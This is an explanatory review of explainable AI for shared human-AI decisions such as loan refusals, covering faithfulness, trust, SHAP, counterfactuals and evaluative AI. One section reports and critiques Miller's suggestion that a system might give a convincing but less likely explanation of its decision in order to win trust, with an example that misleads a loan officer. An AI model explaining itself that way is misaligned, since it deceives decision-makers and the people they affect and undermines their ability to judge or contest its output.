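# Why AI systems explain themselves to the people who decide with them: trust, accountability and other non-technical aims

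## What explanations in shared human-AI decisions are, and what they are for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. The need for such explanations predates the term. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component. Many of today's most accurate models, including neural networks, combine their inputs in ways too complex for a person to follow, so many current methods add a second algorithm that produces an account of what the model did.

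Much of the demand for such explanations comes from decisions that a person and a system reach together. The system recommends something, a person decides, and somebody else is affected by the result or has to answer for it. For instance, a loan officer accepts a system's recommendation to refuse an application. The applicant doesn't get the money, and the bank may later have to defend the refusal to a regulator. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives loan applications, medical diagnoses and jail sentences as examples. It attributes the push for explanations in these settings to laws that require reasons and to the wish to build systems that people can trust. It also mentions debugging as something a system's builders may want.

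### Explanation and justification

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. Miller uses the word for both an answer to a why-question and the exchange in which one party, the explainer, passes knowledge to another, the explainee. A letter saying why a loan was refused is an explanation in the first sense, and a conversation in which the applicant asks why and then asks again is one in the second. In a shared decision, the same person is often both explainee and explainer. For example, a loan officer receives an explanation from the system and then gives one to the applicant, and the two explanations may differ.

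A justification is an account of why a decision is good, and it need not describe how anyone reached it. Suppose the bank writes that refusing risky loans protects customers from debts they cannot repay. That may well be true and a good reason to refuse, but the applicant still doesn't know what in his file led to the refusal.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what in the system produced the output. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision. A system can accurately explain why it refused a sound borrower, and it can also give an invented reason for a correct refusal. They also distinguish faithfulness from understandability, since a complete technical description may be of no use to a lay reader. They give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a new finding in full detail to a colleague and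 much more simply to her parents. On their view, an explanation can leave out detail and still be faithful, though they concede that a short one will not fully characterise the system.

### Trust, reliance and accountability

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the observable behaviour of following the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, stresses the difference because the two do not always go together in practice. A loan officer may distrust a scoring model but follow it because her job gives her little choice. Another may trust it highly only because it tends to agree with him, without ever having assessed its advice.

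Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. If an officer accepts a system's recommendations on ten applications and eight are right, she makes eight good decisions, perhaps more than she would have made alone, but she still overrelies twice. Because she agreed with the system every time, her record does not show whether she could tell good advice from bad, the ability that Raees and Papangelis want researchers to measure.

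The corresponding attitude is justified trust, which is trust that fits what the system can do. Its counterpart is justified mistrust, so an explanation also succeeds if it makes an officer warier of a weak model.

To get there she needs a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves that she can use to predict it. FICO, the company behind the predominant US consumer credit score, tested for something close to this in a 2018 contest. According to Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) in *AI Explainability 360*, the organisers gave data scientists explanations of a credit model, withheld its predictions, and asked them to work out its output. Correct answers made up 70% of an entry's mark and speed the other 30%. The winning entry, from Arya and colleagues' own group at IBM, was a model of two rules with three conditions each. It was 72% accurate at predicting repayment, compared with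 about 74% for the best model of any kind.

Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to answer for a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. When a bank uses a scoring model to refuse a loan, the bank must answer for the refusal, because the model cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. An explanation can at most help the bank answer. Martens and colleagues worry that explanations sometimes create only "an illusion of accountability" while the true reasons for a decision remain unexamined.

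### One refused loan

A small invented example shows how much room there is between one honest explanation and another. A lender's model scores applicants on monthly income, in thousands, and on missed payments:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

The model recommends approval for scores of 10 or above. An applicant with an income of 4 and one missed payment scores 8 − 3 = 5, so the model recommends refusal, and he asks why.

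One way to answer is to compare him with the average applicant, who has an income of 5, no missed payments and a score of 10. His score is 5 points lower. His income is 1 below the average, which contributes −2, and the missed payment contributes −3, so the missed payment is the most important factor in this comparison. Figures like these are called importance weights. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, compute them for models far too complicated to take apart by hand. SHAP switches the inputs from their reference values to the applicant's own values one at a time, repeats this for different orders of switching, and averages the change that each input makes to the score. The order makes no difference here because the score is a plain sum.

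Another way is to give him a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the output to change. These possibilities are easy to compute here.

| Change to the application | Income | Missed payments | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 5 | Refuse |
| Missed payment removed | 4 | 0 | 8 | Refuse |
| Income raised to the average | 5 | 1 | 7 | Refuse |
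| Both of these changes | 5 | 0 | 10 | Approve |
| Income raised to 6.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 10 | Approve |

The missed payment counts most against him, but removing it would still leave him refused. A high enough income would get him the loan even with the missed payment on file, although income counts for less. Both accounts are correct. The weights measure how far each input pulls him below the average applicant. Income can rise above the average, but a count of missed payments cannot fall below zero, so raising his income is the only single change that would work.

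Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, make this point in general form. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs where changing all of them changes the decision but changing only some of them does not. Which sets qualify depends on which replacement values are allowed. If the applicant's values can be replaced only with averages, the only explanation for his refusal is his income and the missed payment together. If income can take any value, income alone is enough. Whoever chooses the replacement values should consider what the explainee can use. In the paper's example, a system warns a man that he has a high risk of heart attack. It may be true that the system would not have warned him if he were a woman, but he can do nothing with that information. They therefore let the designer assign a penalty to each change,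 so that a search finds the practical ones first.

The mismatch between weights and decisions can be worse than in the loan example. One of their constructed cases has three yes-or-no inputs, all of them present, and a positive decision whenever the score reaches 1:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The score is 22, of which SHAP assigns 10 to A₃ and 6 to each of the others. Yet A₃ has no influence on the decision, because either of the other two is enough to reach a score of 1 without it, and if both are missing, A₃ adds nothing. When SHAP is applied to the decision itself, A₃ correctly gets a weight of zero, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct other cases in which quite different ways of deciding produce the same weights. They argue more broadly that explaining a score and explaining a decision are separate tasks. Lenders add their own rules on top of a score, and may, for example,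 accept a fairly risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough.

### Who needs which account

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a bank loan to consider each reader of an explanation in turn, and the same scheme applies to the hypothetical lender.

The formula and the weights are most useful to the engineer. She can check whether missed payments predict default strongly enough to justify 3 points each, or whether a fault in the training data has inflated the figure. She may also want to know where the model is more and less confident.

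The loan officer only has to decide whether to accept this recommendation about this person. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer earlier applicants who resemble this one, along with the bank's decisions about them. The weights also help somewhat, because they show the officer which entry is most worth checking. If the bank recorded the payment as late when it was on time, the officer would want to know before signing.

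The last two rows of the table are the useful ones for the applicant. If he saw a weight of −3 on a missed payment, he might spend months getting the entry corrected and then be refused again.

A regulator learns little from any single refusal and needs to see the whole rule. In the invented case the formula is enough, because it contains only income and missed payments and so cannot be using gender directly. Nobody can read the rule off a real model in this way. For a bank executive, who also cares about overall behaviour, Arya and colleagues suggest a simpler model that approximates the original. Its value to a regulator would depend on how faithful the approximation is.

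Arya and colleagues report in their 2021 paper that a large financial firm wanted fairly similar explanations when it approached IBM for training. For each of its models, the firm asked which inputs matter most in general, which ones drove a given decision, what minimal change would alter that decision, and whether similar inputs lead to the same decision. They add that IBM's own software inspired some of these questions. This makes the list weaker evidence of what banks want, because the firm already knew which questions the software could answer.

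All of these accounts are about the model. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and a refused applicant may easily mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the second. An income of 6.5 would change the recommendation, but no explanation of the model can show whether he would have repaid the loan at his present income.

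### Technical and non-technical aims

An explanation serves a technical aim when someone uses it to find errors in a model or improve it, and a non-technical aim when someone uses it to affect people or institutions, for example to gain trust, assign responsibility, comply with a law or persuade. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanation, and most fit easily into one of these two groups, although they do not use this division themselves.

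1. Winning acceptance for a system, so that people adopt it. This is non-technical.
2. Justifying individual decisions, whether to satisfy customers or to honour ethical principles such as users' control over their data. This is non-technical too.
3. Revealing faulty reasoning while the system is in use, so that someone can correct it. This is technical, though an officer who overrules one bad refusal has repaired a decision and left the model as it was.
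4. Improving the model and the process that produces it, for instance through better training data. This is technical.
5. Long-term learning by everyone involved. This falls on both sides, because Martens and colleagues include learning about machine learning and the model's reasoning as well as about the business and the world.

The division matters because the two groups of aims require different things of an explanation. Technical aims require faithfulness, because an engineer who works from an unfaithful explanation will repair the wrong thing. A bank that wants a satisfied customer, or a manager who wants staff to adopt a new tool, can succeed with an explanation that is merely convincing. Learning again does not fit neatly into either group. Miller calls it the primary function of explanation, but a person can learn something false from an explanation as readily as something true.

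Two cases that Arya and colleagues describe in their 2021 paper illustrate these aims. In one, a semiconductor manufacturer used a model to estimate the quality of chips during etching, and its engineers asked for a small decision tree that they could read. The IBM team used a neural network to raise the tree's performance by about 13%, then reported which inputs mattered most, including certain pressures and the time since the last cleaning. This taught the engineers something about their own factory, and one of them began to control some of these inputs more tightly. The number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

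In the other case, a large corporation's IT division had a system for sorting customer complaints. The system was close to 95% accurate, but people distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. The team generated explanations for misclassified complaints, and the division's experts judged about 80% of the explanations reasonable, compared with 40% under an earlier method. The experts said that in most cases the explanation showed the mistake was acceptable, and they felt this helped build trust. Arya and colleagues report a gain in how people regarded the system but no change in the sorting itself, and their account gives no way to tell whether the added trust was justified. Both accounts come from the makers of the software, and neither includes a comparison group.

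### DARPA's programme

Martens and colleagues credit the term XAI to a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, aimed to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pairs this with the more technical aim of producing models that are easier to explain and still predict well. DARPA therefore sought trust as well as understanding from the outset, and the word "appropriately" shows that it was asking for something close to justified trust.

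*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the program two years into its four-year run. Eleven teams were building explainable systems, and another was studying the psychology of explanation. The explanations were meant for users who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's many alerts to pursue, some of them false alarms. Gunning and Aha held that automatic measures of the model were not enough, and that researchers had to test explanations in experiments with people. The planned measures covered users' satisfaction, their mental models, their performance on a task and the appropriateness of their trust. Finding and correcting the system's errors was also listed, as "extra credit".

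DARPA planned to compare people who worked with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary system that could not explain itself. It treated the usefulness of explanations as something to test. The same approach suits the whole subject, where two questions need evidence: which aims lead people and institutions to ask for explanations or to supply them, and whether the explanations serve those aims.

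## What social science says people use explanations for

Social scientists have studied for decades how people explain decisions to each other. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from this literature and discusses a smaller set that he considered current and relevant. He concentrates on everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, such as the refusal of a loan, and gives little space to scientific explanations of how such things work in general.

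Miller explains the revival of explainable AI mostly in terms of trust. Many AI applications found few users or none, he writes, because of ethical concerns and because the intended users didn't trust them. Researchers hoped that people would understand a more transparent system better and would therefore trust it. Miller calls this the "running hypothesis" and does not test it. It could fail because an explanation may not improve a person's understanding, or because a person who comes to understand a weak system has good reason to trust it less.

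Miller also thinks AI researchers were designing explanations by intuition. He and his colleagues looked at a small sample of papers in the field and found that they typically made no use of social science. He argues that the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it helps a layperson.

### Four findings about explanation

Miller draws four findings from the literature. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect to hear one or two causes, not the complete list. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. And when they explain something, they take into account what the listener already knows.

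Miller considers the finding about contrast the most important. Philosophers call the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative someone had in mind the "foil". Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" works for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but it is useless to someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would have been a reason for that too.

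He shows what this means for a machine by imagining a system that uses a simple table of features to sort images of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders.

| Animal | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Suppose the system labels an image as a fly. Someone who expected a beetle needs to know that the animal has five eyes instead of two. Its six legs are irrelevant, because beetles also have six. Someone who expected a bee needs to know that it has two wings instead of four and no stinger, while its eyes are irrelevant because bees also have five. An explanation that satisfies one person doesn't help the other, even though the system and the label are the same.

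The refused loan applicant from the earlier example also has several possible foils. If he asks why the bank refused him but approved a neighbour who earns 7 and has also missed one payment, the answer is his income alone. If he asks why the bank refused him now but approved him two years ago, when he earned 5 and had missed no payments, the answer is his income and the missed payment. In both questions the foil is a different output, an approval given to somebody else or to him at another time, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes different inputs.

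Experiments give this some support. Miller reports a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which some participants described robots and others explained why a robot belonged to its category. The first group mentioned more features overall, while the second picked out the features that distinguished the categories.

Some explanations may not be contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think that people sometimes ask a plain question out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, mention the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all explanations are contrastive and adds that older theories of explanation could accommodate the claim anyway. Knowing the foil is useful either way, because the explainer can leave out everything the two cases have in common and can see which part of the system the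 person has failed to understand. But many people just ask "why?", so the system has to guess the foil. Miller suggests comparing with the normal case by default. The importance weights were based on a comparison of this kind, between the loan applicant and the average one.

Even when the foil is known, several answers may be possible. When a user asks Miller's imagined system why it chose spider over beetle, it cites the eight legs. According to the table, it could equally have cited the number of eyes, their type or the missing wings. The explainer has to choose, and people choose in fairly regular ways. They favour abnormal causes. People accept "faulty seals" as the reason the space shuttle Challenger exploded, but not "oxygen in the atmosphere". The explosion required both, but oxygen is present at every shuttle launch. People also favour deliberate actions over accidents, and simple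 explanations over complicated ones.

People can prefer a simpler explanation even when a more complex one is more likely. In an experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants read about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Some also received figures on how common each disease was, which implied that the combination was more likely, but many still chose the single disease. Participants preferred the combination only when it was considerably more likely, though the bias shrank when Lombrozo gave them the joint probability directly.

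Miller argues that a statistical generalisation doesn't work well as an explanation by itself. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. She wants to know what was wrong with her answers, or at least why the whole class did badly. Miller labels this finding "Probabilities probably don't matter", which is stronger than his claim, since he accepts that a good explanation should be true or likely.

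The finding that explanations are social comes from treating them as conversation. Miller follows the psychologist Denis Hilton, who applied the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative talk to explanation. Under these maxims, speakers should not say what they believe is false or lack evidence for (quality), should say as much as the listener needs and no more (quantity), and should be relevant (relation), clear and orderly (manner).

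People seem to focus their explanations on what they think the listener doesn't already know. In one experiment, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. If they believed that person already knew about George's character, they talked about the circumstances. If they believed the person knew the circumstances, they talked about his character. Too much information can also do harm. In another study, participants predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, and their predictions became less extreme when the researchers added irrelevant facts about him. The effect vanished when participants were told that the facts had been picked at random, so they had apparently assumed that anything they were told was relevant. An AI system that lists every input to a decision may have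 the same effect on its users.

### What people want from an explanation

Miller claims that learning is the primary function of explanation. In support, he cites Fritz Heider, a founder of this branch of social psychology, who held that people look for explanations to form a stable picture of someone or something, which they can then use for prediction and control. This picture is close to what AI researchers call a mental model. Heider's view fits with the observation that people mostly ask about things that surprised them, since a surprise shows that their picture was wrong somewhere.

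Explaining helps people learn, but it can also mislead them. Miller describes an experiment in which participants learned to sort items into categories from examples. Some had to explain the categories to themselves, while others thought aloud. The explainers did better on items that followed the general pattern and worse on the exceptions. A loan officer who comes up with a neat explanation of how a scoring model behaves could be confident and wrong in the same way, especially about unusual applicants. For this reason Miller takes an interest in the philosopher Douglas Walton's idea of an examination, where the explainer checks understanding by asking new questions, because someone who can only repeat an explanation may not have understood it.

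The psychologist Bertram Malle gives two reasons why people ask for explanations of behaviour. One is to find meaning, by resolving contradictions in what they know. The other is to manage social interaction, which includes creating a shared understanding and changing other people's beliefs, impressions, emotions and actions. Lombrozo lists persuading and assigning blame, as well as learning, among the functions of explanation. She and Daniel Wilkenfeld also note that the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it may have different goals.

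These lists show that non-technical aims are an ordinary part of how people explain things, but not how common each aim is. Miller doesn't count real explanations by purpose, and his word "primary" reflects his judgement about what explanation is for, based on theory and laboratory studies of learning. Those studies are also about people explaining things to people, so one would have to ask users and companies what they want from AI explanations.

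### When the convincing explanation is not the true one

Miller applies the idea of different goals to AI. If a system explains itself to generate trust, he argues, persuading the person that the decision is right could in some cases be more important than conveying its true cause. It may be better to give "a less likely explanation that is more convincing" if the aim is to get the person to act in some positive way. The explanation is then meant to build trust, although the person receiving it wants to understand the decision.

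Later in the review, Miller describes how such an explanation might be chosen. People like explanations that are simple, account for many events and fit what they already believe. When the aim is to report the most likely causes, these qualities can help to choose among likely candidates, but Miller thinks they should count as much as likelihood, or even more, when the aim is trust.

Suppose the loan officer firmly believes that missed payments are the sign of a bad borrower. A system built to win her trust could give the missed payment as its reason for recommending refusal and leave out the applicant's income. The explanation is simple and fits her belief, so she is likely to accept it. But it misleads her, because the model would have recommended refusal even without the missed payment.

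If people prefer simple explanations to likelier ones, as Lombrozo's participants did, then an explainer who wants to be accepted will sometimes choose a different explanation from one who wants to be accurate. The same is true of machines, as long as users judge their explanations roughly as they judge other people's.

But Miller doesn't show that the convincing explanation would win more trust, and one study in his own review is evidence against it. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the underlying causes). Complete but unsound explanations helped people form a mental model but reduced their trust. The study doesn't refute Miller, because the task was low-stakes and the unsound explanations were not written to persuade. Experiments with deliberately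 persuasive explanations test the claim more directly.

The word "likely" is also a problem. Lombrozo's participants had to guess the cause, but Miller says elsewhere in the review that the causes are certain when a system explains its own decision. This is optimistic for methods that only approximate a model, but where it is true, a "less likely" explanation is one that the system's designers could know to be wrong. Giving it would break Grice's maxim of quality, which Miller recommends as a guide for explanations.

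People may suspect that an explanation is meant to win their trust. Miller cites an experiment in which participants read either a bystander's or the driver's account of a car accident. They trusted the bystander's account more, and later remembered only the bystander's false suggestions as facts. Miller infers that users who know an explanation is meant to gain their trust may see it as biased, in which case the explanation could reduce their trust.

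Mittelstadt and colleagues see the same conflict of goals as a danger. An explainer with bad intentions could choose explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision, for instance by making an unjustifiable decision seem rational. They cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's warning that an explanation may attribute a decision to an acceptable feature, such as a postcode, when that feature stands in for one that the law protects. Miller imagines the persuaded person acting "in some positive way", but he doesn't say who decides what is positive. A bank and an applicant it has refused would probably disagree about whether it is positive for the applicant to give up.

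### Responsibility and blame

Choosing which cause to name often amounts to saying who is at fault. Miller quotes the philosopher N. R. Hanson on a death in a road accident, which a physician would attribute to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to the brakes, and a civic planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right, but only the barrister blames the driver, and the planner's explanation suggests that the local authority should have cut the hedge.

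Norms also affect which cause people choose. In a study by Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann, a department allowed only its administrative assistants to take pens from a cupboard. An assistant and a professor each took one, and none were left. Participants rated the professor's contribution more than three times as strong as the assistant's, although both had done the same thing. When the outcome was good, the gap nearly disappeared. Hilton suggests that people in such settings hear "cause" as "morally or institutionally responsible". If so, when a bank tells an applicant that his missed payment caused the refusal, he hears that the refusal is his own fault.

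Miller also describes a formal measure of responsibility by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern:

responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. In the loan example, raising the applicant's income to 6.5 is enough to get him the loan, so N is 0 and his income has a responsibility of 1. Removing the missed payment helps only after his income has risen to 5, so N is 1 and the missed payment has a responsibility of 1/2. The importance weights, however, rank the missed payment above income.

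The measure applies only to what someone has included in the model of the situation. The model here leaves out the manager who set the threshold at 10 and the officer who signed the refusal, but a model can include people. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had teams play a game in which each member counted the triangles in an image, and the team won or lost on its combined accuracy. The measure predicted how participants divided responsibility among the players better than two alternatives did.

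All of this is about how observers assign blame. Accountability also requires a duty to answer and someone who can enforce it, and Miller says little about either. He advises designers to consider norms in areas such as defence and judgements about people, because a system that breaks norms may give the impression of an "immoral machine", but that impression doesn't establish that anyone is at fault. The pen experiment suggests a risk to accountability, since people may blame whoever broke a visible rule and overlook those who designed the arrangement.

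His pages on argument come closer. Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar found that most of the statements people make while explaining back up a claim, so an explainer has to be ready to defend what he says. An applicant who can reply "that payment wasn't late" and get a response is better off than one who receives a letter, but he still needs an appeal procedure or a court to make the bank reconsider.

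### From human explanation to machines

Miller's case for applying this research to AI starts from the fact that people readily treat objects as if they had minds. In 1944 Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Miller concludes that people will expect a machine to explain itself in the terms they use for human behaviour. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because people who describe a triangle as angry won't necessarily want reasons from a credit model, and most of the experiments in the review don't involve AI.

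Mittelstadt and colleagues find a large gap between the explanations Miller describes and those AI researchers produce. Most methods fit a simple model to a complicated one and present the simple model as the explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare this to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which is good enough for much everyday engineering but inaccurate at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows these limits can use it safely, but a refused credit applicant who receives an approximation of the credit model does not know where it stops being accurate.

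An example borrowed from Miller, about classifying arthropods, shows how an approximation can mislead. Someone believes that an animal is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If told it has three wings, they will assume it lost one. If told it has two, they may decide it is a fly. They will accept that it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. A single weight for "wings" can't represent this, because the effect of changing the number of wings depends on the size of the change and on the number of legs.

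Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend giving people affected by decisions explanations that are contrastive, selective and social, and that let them dispute the decision. A computer can find an exact alternative case for a contrastive explanation, but that case may not interest the person who gets it. Their evidence that people want explanations of this kind comes largely from Miller's review, so their agreement with him adds an argument about AI methods but no new data on users.

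### Evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

Miller later doubted that better explanations of a system's recommendations would be enough. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what he thinks is right, even when he isn't confident, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller says that only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster when he surveyed the audience at a talk. This is weak evidence, because the audience was choosing between two descriptions, one of them unflattering.

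In his view, current systems behave like Bluster, making a recommendation and then justifying it. The research he cites suggests that many people pay little attention to the justification. In one of his own studies, many expert board-game players using an AI assistant engaged with neither its recommendations nor its explanations. Some changed how they played, but not enough for a statistically significant improvement in their decisions.

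The most striking change is in Miller's view of contrastive explanation. His earlier review presented it as the form of answer people naturally want, but he now describes it as a means of persuasion, because it gives only the evidence for the recommended option and against the others. A loan officer can learn from it why the system preferred refusal to approval, but not what evidence supports approval. Miller still accepts the earlier findings and expects explanations to remain contrastive and selective, but he wants people to be able to compare any two options on equal terms.

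Miller calls the alternative evaluative AI. The system may narrow down the options but need not recommend one. The person picks an option, asks for the evidence for and against it, and then decides. Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible conditions. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it. Miller supports this approach with a study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who jumped to an initial diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it did best. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

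Miller limits the proposal to decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. For decisions made at scale, he accepts that recommendations may work better. He also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach will probably take more effort. In experiments he cites, people benefited somewhat from designs that made them think before seeing a recommendation, but they liked those designs least.

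Removing the recommendation removes one reason to mislead, because there is no longer an answer to justify. The tool can still mislead, since someone decides which three of seven conditions it highlights and which evidence it shows, and that selection can steer a doctor as effectively as advice can.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the idea to a controlled test, which they believed to be the first. They measured evidence with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

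weight = log [P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | all other hypotheses)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the hypothesis is that a solidly built old house is expensive. In this invented example, 60% of expensive houses are solidly built, compared with 20% of other houses, so solid construction has a weight of log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If 10% of expensive houses are as old as this one, compared with 40% of the others, its age has a weight of log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4. The weights add up to about −0.3, so the two features together count slightly against a high price.

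Laypeople recruited online saw six features of a house and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction. The third group made more accurate decisions than either of the others. It overrelied on the model less than the group that saw predictions, but rejected correct advice slightly more often.

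This is encouraging for Miller's proposal, with some reservations. Pricing houses was a low-stakes task for people with no special expertise, while Miller has accountable experts in mind. The third group saw the evidence for every price at once and did not have to form a hypothesis and ask about it. Participants could also often have worked out the hidden recommendation by comparing the total weights, because the three prices were equally common in the balanced data and the model therefore predicted the one with the highest total. Le and colleagues also found that this group relied more on the displayed evidence than on their own background knowledge. That may be sensible for laypeople, but Miller's proposal was meant to make better use of what the decision-maker already knows.

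Others have since applied the approach to medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents software that shows evidence for and against different diagnoses in images of skin lesions, much as Miller outlined. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running case study in a clinical setting, recommends evaluative AI for experts who make high-consequence decisions and have time to explore the options, though it acknowledges that these experts may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. It cites Miller's 2023 paper for the claim that the extra effort can improve both decisions and trust, but that paper is an argument and contains no test of evaluative AI.

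## Design principles from human factors research

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, share Miller's complaint that AI researchers design explanations by intuition. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical project. The developers start by asserting that a good explanation has some property, such as simplicity. They write an algorithm to match, perhaps one that maps a complex network onto a simpler structure, and call its output an explanation. They never provide evidence that the assertion was justified or that the system helps anyone.

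Mueller and colleagues want developers to study the user's work before choosing an algorithm. In a bank, developers would first find out which applications loan officers hesitate over, what they have to justify to others and how much time they have. The group studied the psychology of explanation for DARPA's programme and drew its advice from some 40 years of research on systems that explain themselves.

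### Lessons from expert systems

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for DARPA, traces that research back to the expert systems of the 1970s. These programs reasoned with rules that their builders had obtained from human specialists. When a doctor asked MYCIN, one of these programs, for an explanation, it translated the rules it had used into English. One rule held that if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. The doctor could read the rule but could not find out why living there mattered, because MYCIN's model of diseases didn't include the reason. Johanna Moore and William Swartout described the belief that restating the rules is enough as the "recap as explanation" myth.

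In the 1980s a second generation of systems was designed to take the user into account. GUIDON, a tutor built on MYCIN's rules, used the patient data a student asked for to infer which rules the student was overlooking. Other systems kept track of what a user already knew to avoid repeating it. Research then dwindled from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. When neural networks revived it, developers again concentrated on exposing the system's inner workings. Mueller and colleagues predicted in the 2019 review that these developers would have to relearn the old lessons while facing a harder problem. MYCIN's rules came from experts' own words and were fairly easy to turn back into English, but a neural network contains no such rules.

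The review also describes an early survey about medical systems, in which explaining decisions to physicians ranked first of 15 desirable abilities and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked 14th. For MYCIN, the review lists several practical obstacles. Staff had to enter the data by hand, clinics and wards had no computer terminals, and a consultation took 20 minutes. Better explanations would have solved none of these problems, although several researchers concluded that expert systems failed because they explained themselves badly. The history therefore supports studying the user's work first more strongly than it supports the claim that explanations decide whether people adopt a system.

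### Six things to measure

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring several effects of an explanation separately to judge whether it works. Most of the six areas of measurement listed in the 2021 paper come from this work.

Goodness covers qualities that a researcher can check without users, such as whether an explanation is correct, complete and clear. Satisfaction is the user's own assessment of the explanation, and is listed separately from justified trust. Researchers can assess a user's mental model by asking what the system will do next or why it might fail. Performance is how well the person and the system do the job together. Licensure, an idea from another group, means permitting a system to perform particular tasks in future. This matters when a system keeps learning after its developers have tested it. Mueller and colleagues suggest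 that some capabilities might be licensed only if the system can explain itself well enough.

Improving one of these areas does not necessarily improve the others. Suppose a bank uses a model with hundreds of inputs and shows the loan officer every step of the calculation. The explanation is correct and complete, so it meets most criteria for a good explanation, but she may learn nothing from it. A friendly paragraph might satisfy her more and still leave her unable to predict what the model will do with the next applicant. Even a good understanding of the model won't improve her decisions if its mistakes depend on facts missing from the application form.

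Measuring trust alone can also mislead researchers about performance. In experiments on process control, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found that a machine's errors could reduce operators' trust without affecting overall performance.

Mueller and colleagues treat reliance, like trust, as something users report about themselves, but an officer who says she relies on a model may still overrule it often. To find out whether her reliance is appropriate, someone has to compare her decisions with the model's advice and with the correct answers.

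### Trust and mistrust, justified or not

Robert Hoffman, a member of the group, distinguished justified from unjustified trust, and justified from unjustified mistrust. Suppose the lender's model predicts repayment well for people on salaries but badly for seasonal workers, because it uses only one month's income. The officer would be justified in trusting its predictions for salaried applicants and mistrusting them for seasonal workers, and unjustified in doing the reverse.

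| | Salaried applicants: model reliable | Seasonal workers: model unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer trusts the model** | Justified trust | Unjustified trust |
| **Officer mistrusts the model** | Unjustified mistrust | Justified mistrust |

Mueller and colleagues count both justified trust and justified mistrust as good outcomes of an explanation, because both help a person decide which tasks to leave to the system. The officer, for example, should use the model's guidance on salaried applicants and assess seasonal workers herself.

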